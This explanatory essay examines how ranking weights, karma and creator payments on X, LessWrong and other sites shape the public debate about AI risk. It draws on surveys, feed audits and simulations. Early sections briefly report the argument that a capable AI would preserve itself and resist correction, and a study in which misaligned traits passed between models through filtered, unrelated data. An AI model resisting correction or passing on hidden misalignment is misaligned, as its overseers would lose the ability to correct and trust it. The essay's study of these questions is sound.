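# How platform incentives affect the quality of debate about AI risk

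## The debate about AI risk and the sites where it takes place

AI risk refers to the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause, from present ones such as job loss to the extinction of humanity. "Existential risk" covers only extinction and comparable catastrophes. Philosophers and computer scientists have written about AI risk for decades, but the debate reached a wide public only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of it now takes place on the microblog X (formerly Twitter), the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), and arXiv, an archive of preprints, which are research papers made public before peer review. The sites differ in how they determine which contributions readers see and which writers gain standing. A writer who wants readers has reason to write what gets promoted on the site, and that may make the debate better or worse.

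### What people disagree about

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out two branches of the case for existential risk. People could misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen, or an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The second worry is more prominent in the literature, and the argument for it starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what we want a machine to do. Whatever its goal, a capable system has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, because it cannot reach the goal otherwise (philosophers call this "instrumental convergence"). A system that can improve its own design might soon far surpass human intelligence. It would then resist correction, probably successfully. Sceptics reject different steps of this argument, so two of them may agree on little besides the conclusion.

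Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 percent, with the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field also emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people who work or study in AI, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it goes wrong, and others saw it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Although 43 percent thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares are rough because only 10 percent of those contacted responded. The recruiting may also have exaggerated the divide, since most of the safety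 researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, so two people may give different odds because they have different events in mind.

People disagree as much about timing. Field's survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research, and 42 percent agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put "powerful AI" one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Field cautions that surveys on this subject become outdated within a few years, and that surely includes Field's own.

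Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as biased systems, misinformation and the loss of privacy, and that it benefits AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and find it weak. They see no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Their reply does not show that attention is unlimited, however, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. They also note that the critics make their case in interviews, in blog posts and on X and LinkedIn, and hardly ever in journals, where the other side has published at length.

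Internet Governance Project (2026) describes two stories that cannot both guide policy. In one, the world should slow down and cooperate to keep control of the technology. In the other, the United States must accelerate to beat China, and safety rules imposed in advance are obstacles. It adds that many of the major players want to believe both. Even people who agree on the problem may disagree about what to do. Amodei wants to begin with laws that make companies disclose what they are doing, then base stricter rules on what the disclosures show. Transformer objects that this approach is too slow for anyone who expects powerful AI within two years.

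### The camps

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, sorts the participants into two warring camps and a cautious middle. Under "doomers" it lists Amodei, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The accelerationists include the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; AFP places LeCun near them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon stand in the middle, along with OpenAI, which talks of the dangers while speeding up. Each camp accuses the other of serving its own pocket. Accelerationists say that the warnings are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, and their opponents point to the fortunes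 that accelerationists make from AI.

People mostly apply the word "doomer" to others, and it covers too much, since it takes in both Amodei, who builds the technology, and Yudkowsky, who wants it stopped. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, places the two in rival wings of one "AI safety" camp, which objects that companies are gathering enormous power without answering for the harm they impose on everyone else. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that depends partly on a major funder of that camp. The guide nonetheless presents the case made by accelerationists, who argue that delay means lives lost and discoveries missed, and that safety rules can protect large incumbents or hand governments too much power. It also covers people whom AFP leaves out. The ethics and bias camp, to which Gebru belongs, is concerned with discrimination, the treatment of data workers, copyright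 and energy use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology", transformative in the way that electricity was, and reject predictions of both utopia and doom.

Several of these groups are closely tied to a particular site. Justen traces the safety camp to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list whose members were impatient for advanced AI, and then to LessWrong, where people took AGI seriously long before the mainstream did. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, grew out of the culture of X in late 2022. The ethics camp has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI that Justen names after the microblog Bluesky. These ties make it hard to separate a site's effect on its users from the views they already held when they joined.

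### The route of a claim

A safety finding from July 2025 shows how claims move from one site to another. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. A "teacher" model that prefers owls produced sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, so a developer could filter every visible sign of it out of the training data and still transmit it. The effect occurred only when both models started from the same base model.

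Cloud and colleagues posted the preprint on arXiv, where researchers write for other researchers. Moderators screen submissions, but readers can't vote on them and the site lists new papers by subject and date, so researchers who want a large audience must find it elsewhere. The team also published summaries on Anthropic's alignment blog and on LessWrong. They put the condition in the opening paragraph of the LessWrong post, next to links to the paper, the code and a thread on X. LessWrong's readers include safety researchers, staff of AI companies and hobbyists who like long arguments. They vote posts up or down, which produces a score called karma, and posts with more karma stay in view longer. The EA Forum runs on related software and ranks posts in much the same way. It is for people who want to use evidence to do the most good, and who often fund or staff safety work.

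X has by far the most mixed audience of the four sites, including researchers, investors, journalists, politicians and casual users. Its main feed ranks posts largely by how much a model predicts each user will engage with them, through likes, replies, reposts and time spent. Most posts are short, and long arguments have to be split into threads.

The finding then spread to readers who do not follow arXiv. On 22 July, Willison (2025) described it for programmers and included the condition, but wrote that both models need the same "base architecture". This is a looser requirement, since two models can share an architecture without sharing a starting point. Schneier (2025), in *Subliminal Learning in AIs*, copied the summary, including the condition, for readers interested in security. The linguistics blog Language Log titled its post *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, a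 joke from the X thread. On a podcast of the law firm Paul, Weiss, the host recommended the blog post to listeners because it "is a lot shorter" than the paper.

The condition survived several of these retellings, so a claim can keep its caveats as it spreads. Later work challenged the condition itself. *Nature* published an extended version of the paper, and a summary at the DAIR.AI Academy, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, reports new tests on images of handwritten digits in which traits passed between models with different starting points. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes the finding on other grounds, attributing the effect to LoRA, a method that reduces the computing power needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights. Corrections like these start on arXiv and have to spread through the same sites as the original claim, usually with less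 novelty to attract attention.

A case from September 2026 shows the step from X to the news more clearly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned over safety. The announcement spread so widely that *Variety*, *TIME* and NBC News ran stories and Fox conducted an interview, according to The Daily Wire. Lambert (2026) remarks in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the views of the risk that reached the masses were some of the most extreme.

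### Calibration, nuance and polarization

"Quality of debate" can mean several things, and a site may improve one while harming another.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches outcomes. Someone who makes a hundred predictions about AI at 70 percent confidence, such as that a given company will release a given kind of model by December, is well calibrated if about seventy come true. Nobody can score Yampolskiy's 99 percent this way, because extinction is a single event and nobody would be left to check the forecast. People can check Amodei's forecast of one or two years once that time has passed. Evidence on calibration in this debate has to come from shorter-term forecasts like his, and how far skill at those extends to forecasting extinction is an open question.

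A nuanced claim includes its conditions, its uncertainty and the evidence against it. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and many others signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Morris (2026) writes in *VET* that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time. Headlines then implied that credible authorities thought extinction might be near. Morris considers such outcomes extremely unlikely and so has a stake in reading the signatories this way. The statement was also a single sentence with no probability or date, so its drafters had left out much of the nuance before any journalist saw it.

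Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on a question. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that, in a collection of arguments by named speakers, 87 of 209 conclusions about existential risk were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and only 16 were neutral. Affective polarization is dislike of the people on the other side, however close their positions are. When Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, he was attacking a group of people and their motives, not an estimate of risk. The dislike can also take the form of snobbery. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast episode on the EA Forum, describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

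The two kinds of polarization do not always go together. Defenders of the "normal technology" view and the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, have widely different forecasts. In November 2025, they wrote an essay together on what they agreed about, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025).

Civility does not show whether forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose people forecast twenty yes-or-no questions about what AI will do next year, and ten turn out yes. If everyone on a courteous forum gives each question a 90 percent chance of yes, they expect eighteen and are badly overconfident. Two groups on X might call each other cultists and shills and fight about whose fault it will be, but if both give each question a 50 percent chance, their forecasts are right on average. Nuance can also fail to help, since a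 post may list every caveat and still put 90 percent on things that happen half the time.

### Evidence from other topics

Few researchers have measured how platform incentives affect debate about AI risk. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes the study of AI discourse at scale as still "relatively small". It is itself among the largest such studies, drawing on millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. It maps how people frame AI, such as whether they see it as a tool or a mind and whether they want to slow its development or speed it up. The study was not designed to test whether a feed or a voting system pushes people from one frame to another.

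The experiments that do test such things mostly concern party politics or social media in general, but the camps in the AI risk debate cut across the parties. According to Justen, when allies of Sacks tried in July 2025 to penalise American states for regulating AI, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both opposed the proposal, which failed by 99 votes to 1. Most users of X also lack the lifelong loyalty to a camp in this debate that they may have to a party. A feed might therefore stir up less hostility over AI than over elections, but it might also change opinions more, because fewer people have made up their minds. Experiments on Democrats and Republicans cannot establish whether either effect occurs in the AI debate.

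Findings that don't depend on political party should carry over best to the debate about AI risk. If people copy the votes they can see, or drop qualifications when space is short, it would be surprising if they didn't also do so when discussing AI. The size of an effect may not carry over, because the people who argue about AI risk on LessWrong are few, practised and self-selected. An effect measured in a broad sample of Facebook users may be much larger or smaller among them.

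*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media posts to track the harms that people attribute to AI, warns that researchers often choose such data because it is plentiful and easy to get, and that platforms now hold a growing amount of AI-written text. Even an archive without AI-written text contains only what people posted under the site's rules at the time. To learn what they would have posted under different rules, researchers need an experiment or a comparison of posts from before and after a rule change.

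## Theory of how rewarding attention can distort an argument

Most explanations of how a site like X might distort debate begin with engagement-based ranking, the method behind X's default feed, "For You". For every candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that X has chosen and adds up the products:

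score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Posts with high scores go near the top, where users are most likely to see them. X's choice of weights therefore affects which arguments reach many people.

### The weights

In 2023, Twitter published a set of weights its recommendation algorithm used to score posts. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1 and a reply for 13.5, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", counted for −74, and a report for −369. An online tool, the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, gives the example of a post with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply. The like adds 0.10 to the score and the reply adds 0.675, nearly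 seven times as much, though a reply is only a quarter as likely. Some early commentary misreported the weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, equates a reply with 27 reposts, but a reply was equal to 27 likes.

Arvind Narayanan, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, warned that platforms often change their weights, and X has changed its own. The company released new code in January 2026, when its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that media researchers did not find the release very meaningful, partly because X had left unclear what data the model learns from. A much larger release in August included the weights, according to a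 TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The trade site Social Media Today lists the main weights.

| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A reply now counts ten times as much as a like, down from 27 times. Posts that people copy and share elsewhere get the largest reward in the table, whether people share them to recommend or mock them.

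Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will react to a post in a given way, not the number of reactions it has already received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the code, explains that people were therefore wrong to calculate, after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to make any difference. X then adjusts the sum, multiplying a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third about 44 percent. When two users follow each other, the weight of a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

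An invented example shows how the August weights work. A researcher posts a careful estimate of the risk from AI, and the model predicts that a certain reader has a 6 percent chance of liking it and a 1 percent chance of replying. Counting only those reactions, the post scores 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. Another post calls everyone in the opposing camp a liar. The same reader has a 4 percent chance of liking it and a 5 percent chance of replying, so it scores 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27, more than three times as much, because an angry reply counts as much as a thoughtful one. However, if the reader also has a one in a thousand chance of reporting the second post, its score drops by 0.234 to 0.036, below the careful post's. The formula therefore gives higher scores to posts that people argue with but don't report. Since the predictions differ by reader, an insult to "doomers" may rank lower in the feeds of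 people who worry about AI and higher in the feeds of people who enjoy the insult.

People outside X cannot check that the published code is the code that runs.

### What X pays for

X has also paid some of its users since July 2023. At one stage their earnings depended on likes and replies from paying subscribers, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *X (Twitter) Ads Revenue Sharing*. In January 2026 the company switched to counting how often subscribers saw a post in their home feed, according to its announcement, *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026). Mercante (2026) writes in *X creates a new revenue model for creators* that the scheme paid people even if they recycled other people's posts or deliberately made readers angry.

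In September 2026, X replaced it with the *Original Content Rewards Program*, which still pays by the view, counting each Premium subscriber once per post. The program pays only for work the writer created, including commentary on other people's work but not copies of it. Writers may not keep asking readers for likes or replies. They earn nothing from misleading posts or posts with a Community Note, a correction that other users have written and rated helpful. To join, a writer needs at least 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed views from verified users in 90 days.

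The new rules should discourage plagiarism, but they probably do less about exaggeration. Writers earn from views in a feed that X orders by predicted reactions, so a post that provokes replies can still earn more than one that doesn't. The ban on misleading content hardly applies to forecasts, because nobody can yet show that a prediction of catastrophe by 2035 is false. Paying for longer work doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate either. In January, X offered a $1 million prize for an article of at least 1,000 words and judged entries primarily on views.

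Few researchers at AI companies or universities are likely to depend on this money. They may care more about followers and status, which also come from attention. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* treats status and connection as basic human motives that influence what people post and how they respond to feedback.

### Selection, learning, departure and impression

Rewarding attention could distort a debate in four ways. Extreme posts may reach more people (selection), writers may repeat what was rewarded (learning), people who dislike the result may leave (departure), and readers may assume that the posts they see represent what people think (impression). These effects can occur together or separately.

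To see how selection works, take 100 people who write about AI risk equally often. Eighty hold moderate views and 20 hold extreme ones, and an extreme post reaches five times as many readers as a moderate one. For every 80 views that the moderates get, the extreme writers get 20 × 5 = 100. Extreme posts then fill 100/180, or 56 percent, of what readers see, although no writer has changed their mind. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

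| Reach of an extreme post relative to a moderate one | Share of views with 5 extreme writers in 100 | Share of views with 20 extreme writers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 20% |
| 1.2 times | 6% | 23% |
| 2 times | 10% | 33% |
| 5 times | 21% | 56% |
| 10 times | 34% | 71% |

Extreme posts become the majority only when their advantage in reach exceeds the ratio of moderate to extreme writers, which is four to one in the original example and nineteen to one if there are only five extreme writers. A small advantage barely matters, so researchers have to measure how much a feed favours extreme posts, not just whether it does. The example also assumes that everyone posts equally often. Without X's discount for repeated posts, extreme writers who posted twice as often as moderate ones would double their advantage.

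Selection can also make the average forecast in a feed overconfident even when the average among its writers is not. Suppose the 80 moderates give some event a 10 percent chance of happening next year and the 20 extreme writers give it 90 percent. The writers' average is 26 percent, but with the fivefold advantage the average forecast that readers see is 54 percent. If events of this kind happen about a quarter of the time, the writers' average is about right, but the average that readers see is more than twice the true rate. If the extreme writers are instead split evenly, with ten at each end, the distortions largely cancel in the average, but moderate posts still shrink from 80 to 44 percent of what people see, so the debate looks more polarized than it is.

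Writers change their style as they learn what gets attention. Someone whose blunt post did well may leave "probably" out of the next one and move the caveats to the end of a thread, where few people will read them. If one moderate in ten adopts the extreme style each month, 58 moderates remain after three months, and extreme posts fill 78 percent of what readers see. Writers' style can change well before their beliefs do, in which case their posts lose nuance first. Some writers have reasons to resist. A scientist who exaggerates on X may lose the respect of colleagues, and a forecaster with a public record risks damaging it.

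Moderates leaving has a similar effect on the feed, even if nobody changes their style. If half of the 80 moderates tire of the quarrelling and stop posting, the 20 extreme writers fill 71 percent of what readers see. Researchers can't distinguish this from writers learning a more extreme style by looking only at the average post each month, so they need to follow the same accounts over time. They should also find out where people went, since a moderate who gives up on X may go on arguing on LessWrong, leaving each site more uniform than before.

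Rewarding attention can distort readers' impression of who is in the debate. A reader who treats the feed as a fair sample will think that 56 percent of the writers are extreme, when 20 percent are. The sociologist Chris Bail calls this kind of distortion the "social media prism". An accelerationist who mostly sees safety advocates' most apocalyptic posts may come to despise the whole camp, including people whose forecasts are close to the accelerationist's own. Hostility between the camps, or affective polarization, then rises even though positions have not changed. Moderates may also conclude that they are outnumbered and go quiet, which brings the actual share of extreme writers closer to what the feed suggests. Readers who know that the feed favours extreme posts can correct for this only if they have some idea of how large the effect is.

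### Why such posts get reactions

The example depends on extreme posts getting more reactions. William Brady and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for this in *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*. People learn much of what they know from others but cannot attend to everyone, so they favour prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional ("PRIME") information. This bias is useful in a small community, where respected people often have skills worth copying and moral anger often means that somebody has broken a rule the group depends on. Algorithms that promote whatever gets reactions end up exploiting the bias. They fill feeds with so much PRIME content that it becomes less informative, and users get a false picture of what their group thinks and approves of. Brady and colleagues expect more conflict and misinformation as a result.

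The theory's account of prestige fits the AI risk debate well. People who lack expertise find it hard to judge who has it, as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* points out, and a person's success may be luck. Copying those whom others respect is easier, and Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, found support for the main predictions of this idea in an online learning task. Few readers can check a technical argument about whether an AI system would resist correction, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. Job titles and follower counts are much easier to judge. Prestige need not favour extreme views, though, since a cautious professor with a million followers also benefits from it.

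A recommendation algorithm can also improve what people learn. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* models a population whose members copy useful traits from one another or from an algorithm. The algorithm has full information about the value of each trait and recommends the most valuable one that the learner is ready for. In this model, the two kinds of learning help each other. X has no such information about which claims about AI are true, and ranks posts by predicted reactions. If Brady and colleagues are right, the problem is what the algorithm maximises, and an algorithm with a better target could help.

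### Do users want it?

Some evidence suggests that social media feeds don't simply give people what they like. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected users of X about their personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds. Users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, and the "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with their values than posts that matched them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which feeds ranked by users' stated values differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds.

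Stated values are imperfect evidence of what people want, because some people enjoy a quarrel and would not admit it in a survey. Seeing disagreement can also be useful, and a feed that perfectly matched an accelerationist's values might never show the best argument for slowing AI development. Ziv Epstein, first author of the study of 715 users, acknowledges that ranking by values could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

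Users also choose much of what they see through the accounts they follow. Someone who follows only accelerationists will get a one-sided feed however the posts are ordered, and X adds to this by ranking posts lower when they come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Auditors can separate the effects of following and ranking by comparing a ranked and a chronological feed for the same person. But the ranking may already have influenced whom that person follows, because it shows users some posts from accounts they don't follow. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, described in Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the ranked feed's effects on political opinions persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. One possible reason is that they kept following accounts they had found through the ranking.

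### Division among simulated users

Debate might also divide in the same way without any ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a small platform to test this. Its 500 users were personas drawn from an American election survey, each with a party, age, religion and hobbies. The language model GPT-4o-mini made their decisions. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from others.

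The users sorted themselves by party, with about 92 percent of follows going to someone in the same party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this by subtracting same-party from cross-party follows and dividing by the total, which gives −1 if everyone follows only their own party. The average over five runs was −0.84. Attention was also very unequal, as a tenth of the users had 75 to 80 percent of the followers and a tenth of the posts got 90 percent of the reposts. Users with more extreme views had slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlation was only 0.11 for followers, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation, and 0.09 for reposts.

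Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. They suggest that people repost posts that provoke an emotional reaction, others discover new accounts through the reposts, and the network grows around that material. However, the basic version of their platform did rank the posts it showed from strangers, choosing five by popularity. The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test. Partisan sorting did not decline in that version, which supports their conclusion about sorting. Follower inequality fell sharply, from 0.83 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one user has everything, so popularity ranking had caused much of the concentration. The link between extreme views and influence became stronger in the chronological version, contrary to what the selection mechanism predicts.

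Other changes to the platform achieved little. Boosting posts from the opposing party had hardly any effect because users kept engaging with their own side. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened the link between extremity and influence and moved the sorting figure to −0.74. However, it also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

The sorting result may not carry over to AI risk. Every persona was described as having a party or not, and language models have learned from a great deal of text about how Democrats and Republicans treat each other. There is no equally familiar pattern for how people who argue about AI behave. The simulated users also could not leave the platform, so the simulation cannot test whether users would leave.

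Simulated users differ from people in ways that could push the results in either direction. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) finds that their responses vary 20 to 300 times less than human ones, and that they are useful for average effects but poor for the extremes of a distribution, which is a serious weakness in a study of extreme users. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that they also tend to drift towards consensus where people would keep fighting, so a simulation may understate conflict. But the same guide warns that language models flatten identity groups, which might exaggerate partisan sorting. The bias named in the title of *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) would matter a great deal here, since Larooij and Törnberg's main result concerns how attitudes shape a network.

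Researchers often check only whether a simulation's output looks plausible or has the right overall statistics, and *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a "validation crisis". Larooij and Törnberg had already critically examined the method in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), and they call their own findings a starting point for further inquiry.

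A more recent simulation includes a partial check against people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts from X. News accounted for 1.1 percent of reactions in unmodified feeds, 7.6 percent after the researchers added two news posts at random positions, and 40.8 percent when they put those two posts near the top. If people responded as strongly to position, whoever set the ranking would have great power over what they discussed. But the model read all 40 posts at once, unlike a person scrolling through a feed, and the analysis left out simulated users who never reacted. Li and colleagues found that adding news had an effect in the same direction as in an earlier study of human users, but they made no such comparison for the much larger effect of moving posts to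 the top.

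## Audits and experiments on ranked feeds

Engagement-based ranking could distort a debate by showing people more hostile or extreme posts, which may then change their opinions or their feelings about each other. Researchers have tested both effects on X, Facebook and Instagram, nearly always studying American party politics. They usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. They report many results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

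### What ranking adds to a feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) audited the ranking on Twitter (now X) in February 2023 with 806 American users. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick out the most striking results afterwards. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, reporting which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how far left or right the tweet leaned and whether its author was attacking the other side.

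Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the chronological feed. They were also more partisan (further from the political centre) and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. People felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected ranking to make readers happier and less angry, since a platform wants people to come back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results, so readers' biases probably don't explain the pattern.

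Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each participant, so participants' choice of accounts cannot explain the extra anger. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, measured the difference in more concrete terms. In the summer of 2023, several hundred of their participants saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The mix of accounts and opinions also differed:

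| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |

In the earlier example of 100 writers, the 20 extreme ones filled more than half of the feed once their posts reached five times as many readers. Activists had a much smaller advantage on X. Their share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent, which implies a reach about 1.4 times that of other accounts. With that advantage, the 20 extreme writers would supply only 26 percent of views. But activists aren't necessarily extreme, and these figures ignore how long people look at each post, so the angriest posts may gain more. News outlets' share changed far more, falling by over half.

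Both comparisons probably understate the total effect of ranking, which has already influenced whom people follow.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also found that people rated the tweets the algorithm chose for them slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18 SD. Twitter had found in internal tests that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. Time spent and reactions are therefore poor guides to which political posts people would choose on reflection.

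One alternative is to rank posts by what people say they want. To test this, the researchers scored each of the roughly 20 tweets that a person had rated: 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed.

The drawback is that the new feed achieved this almost entirely by removing things that people disliked hearing from the other side. It showed fewer tweets by political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on opponents. It also did not differ significantly from Twitter's feed in how it made people feel about either side. If the same thing happened in the AI debate, an accelerationist would see fewer posts calling accelerationists reckless but about as many calling safety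 advocates a cult.

This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that did not attack opponents, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. They also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half selected by Twitter's ranking, and these may have included few civil tweets from opponents. A platform could choose from many more tweets. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced how much people saw from their own race or religion. People may want to hear from other social groups but not from political opponents, and nobody has tested whether the camps in the AI debate see each other more as social groups or as political opponents.

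### Turning ranking off

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test whether people's attitudes change when they leave a ranked feed. During the 2020 American election, from late September to late December, some users kept the usual ranked feed and others had a chronological one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

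Compared with Facebook's ranked feed, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, as Iyer reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on both platforms. Yet over the three months, their issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly compared with those of people who kept the ranked feed.

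Two companion experiments on Facebook also left polarization unchanged. In one, researchers cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and in the other they removed all reshared posts. People who saw no reshares knew less about the news, because more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones.

The ranked feed was unusual at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. In separate data from Meta, they found that the share of news views from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than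 usual. They may have missed some harm that the normal ranked feed does, though nobody has shown that the emergency changes affected polarization.

Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. According to Princeton SPIA, the company could reject a study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings. But Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the project, as saying Meta set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous.

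### Turning ranking on

People who have used a ranked feed for years may already have absorbed whatever effect it has. Gauthier and colleagues could test this on X because it lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 24 percent of their participants were already using the chronological one. Without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, so some people switched ranking on, some switched it off and the rest kept the feed they had. About 85 percent said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

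Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one moved several opinions to the right. Among people who switched, 25.2 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction.

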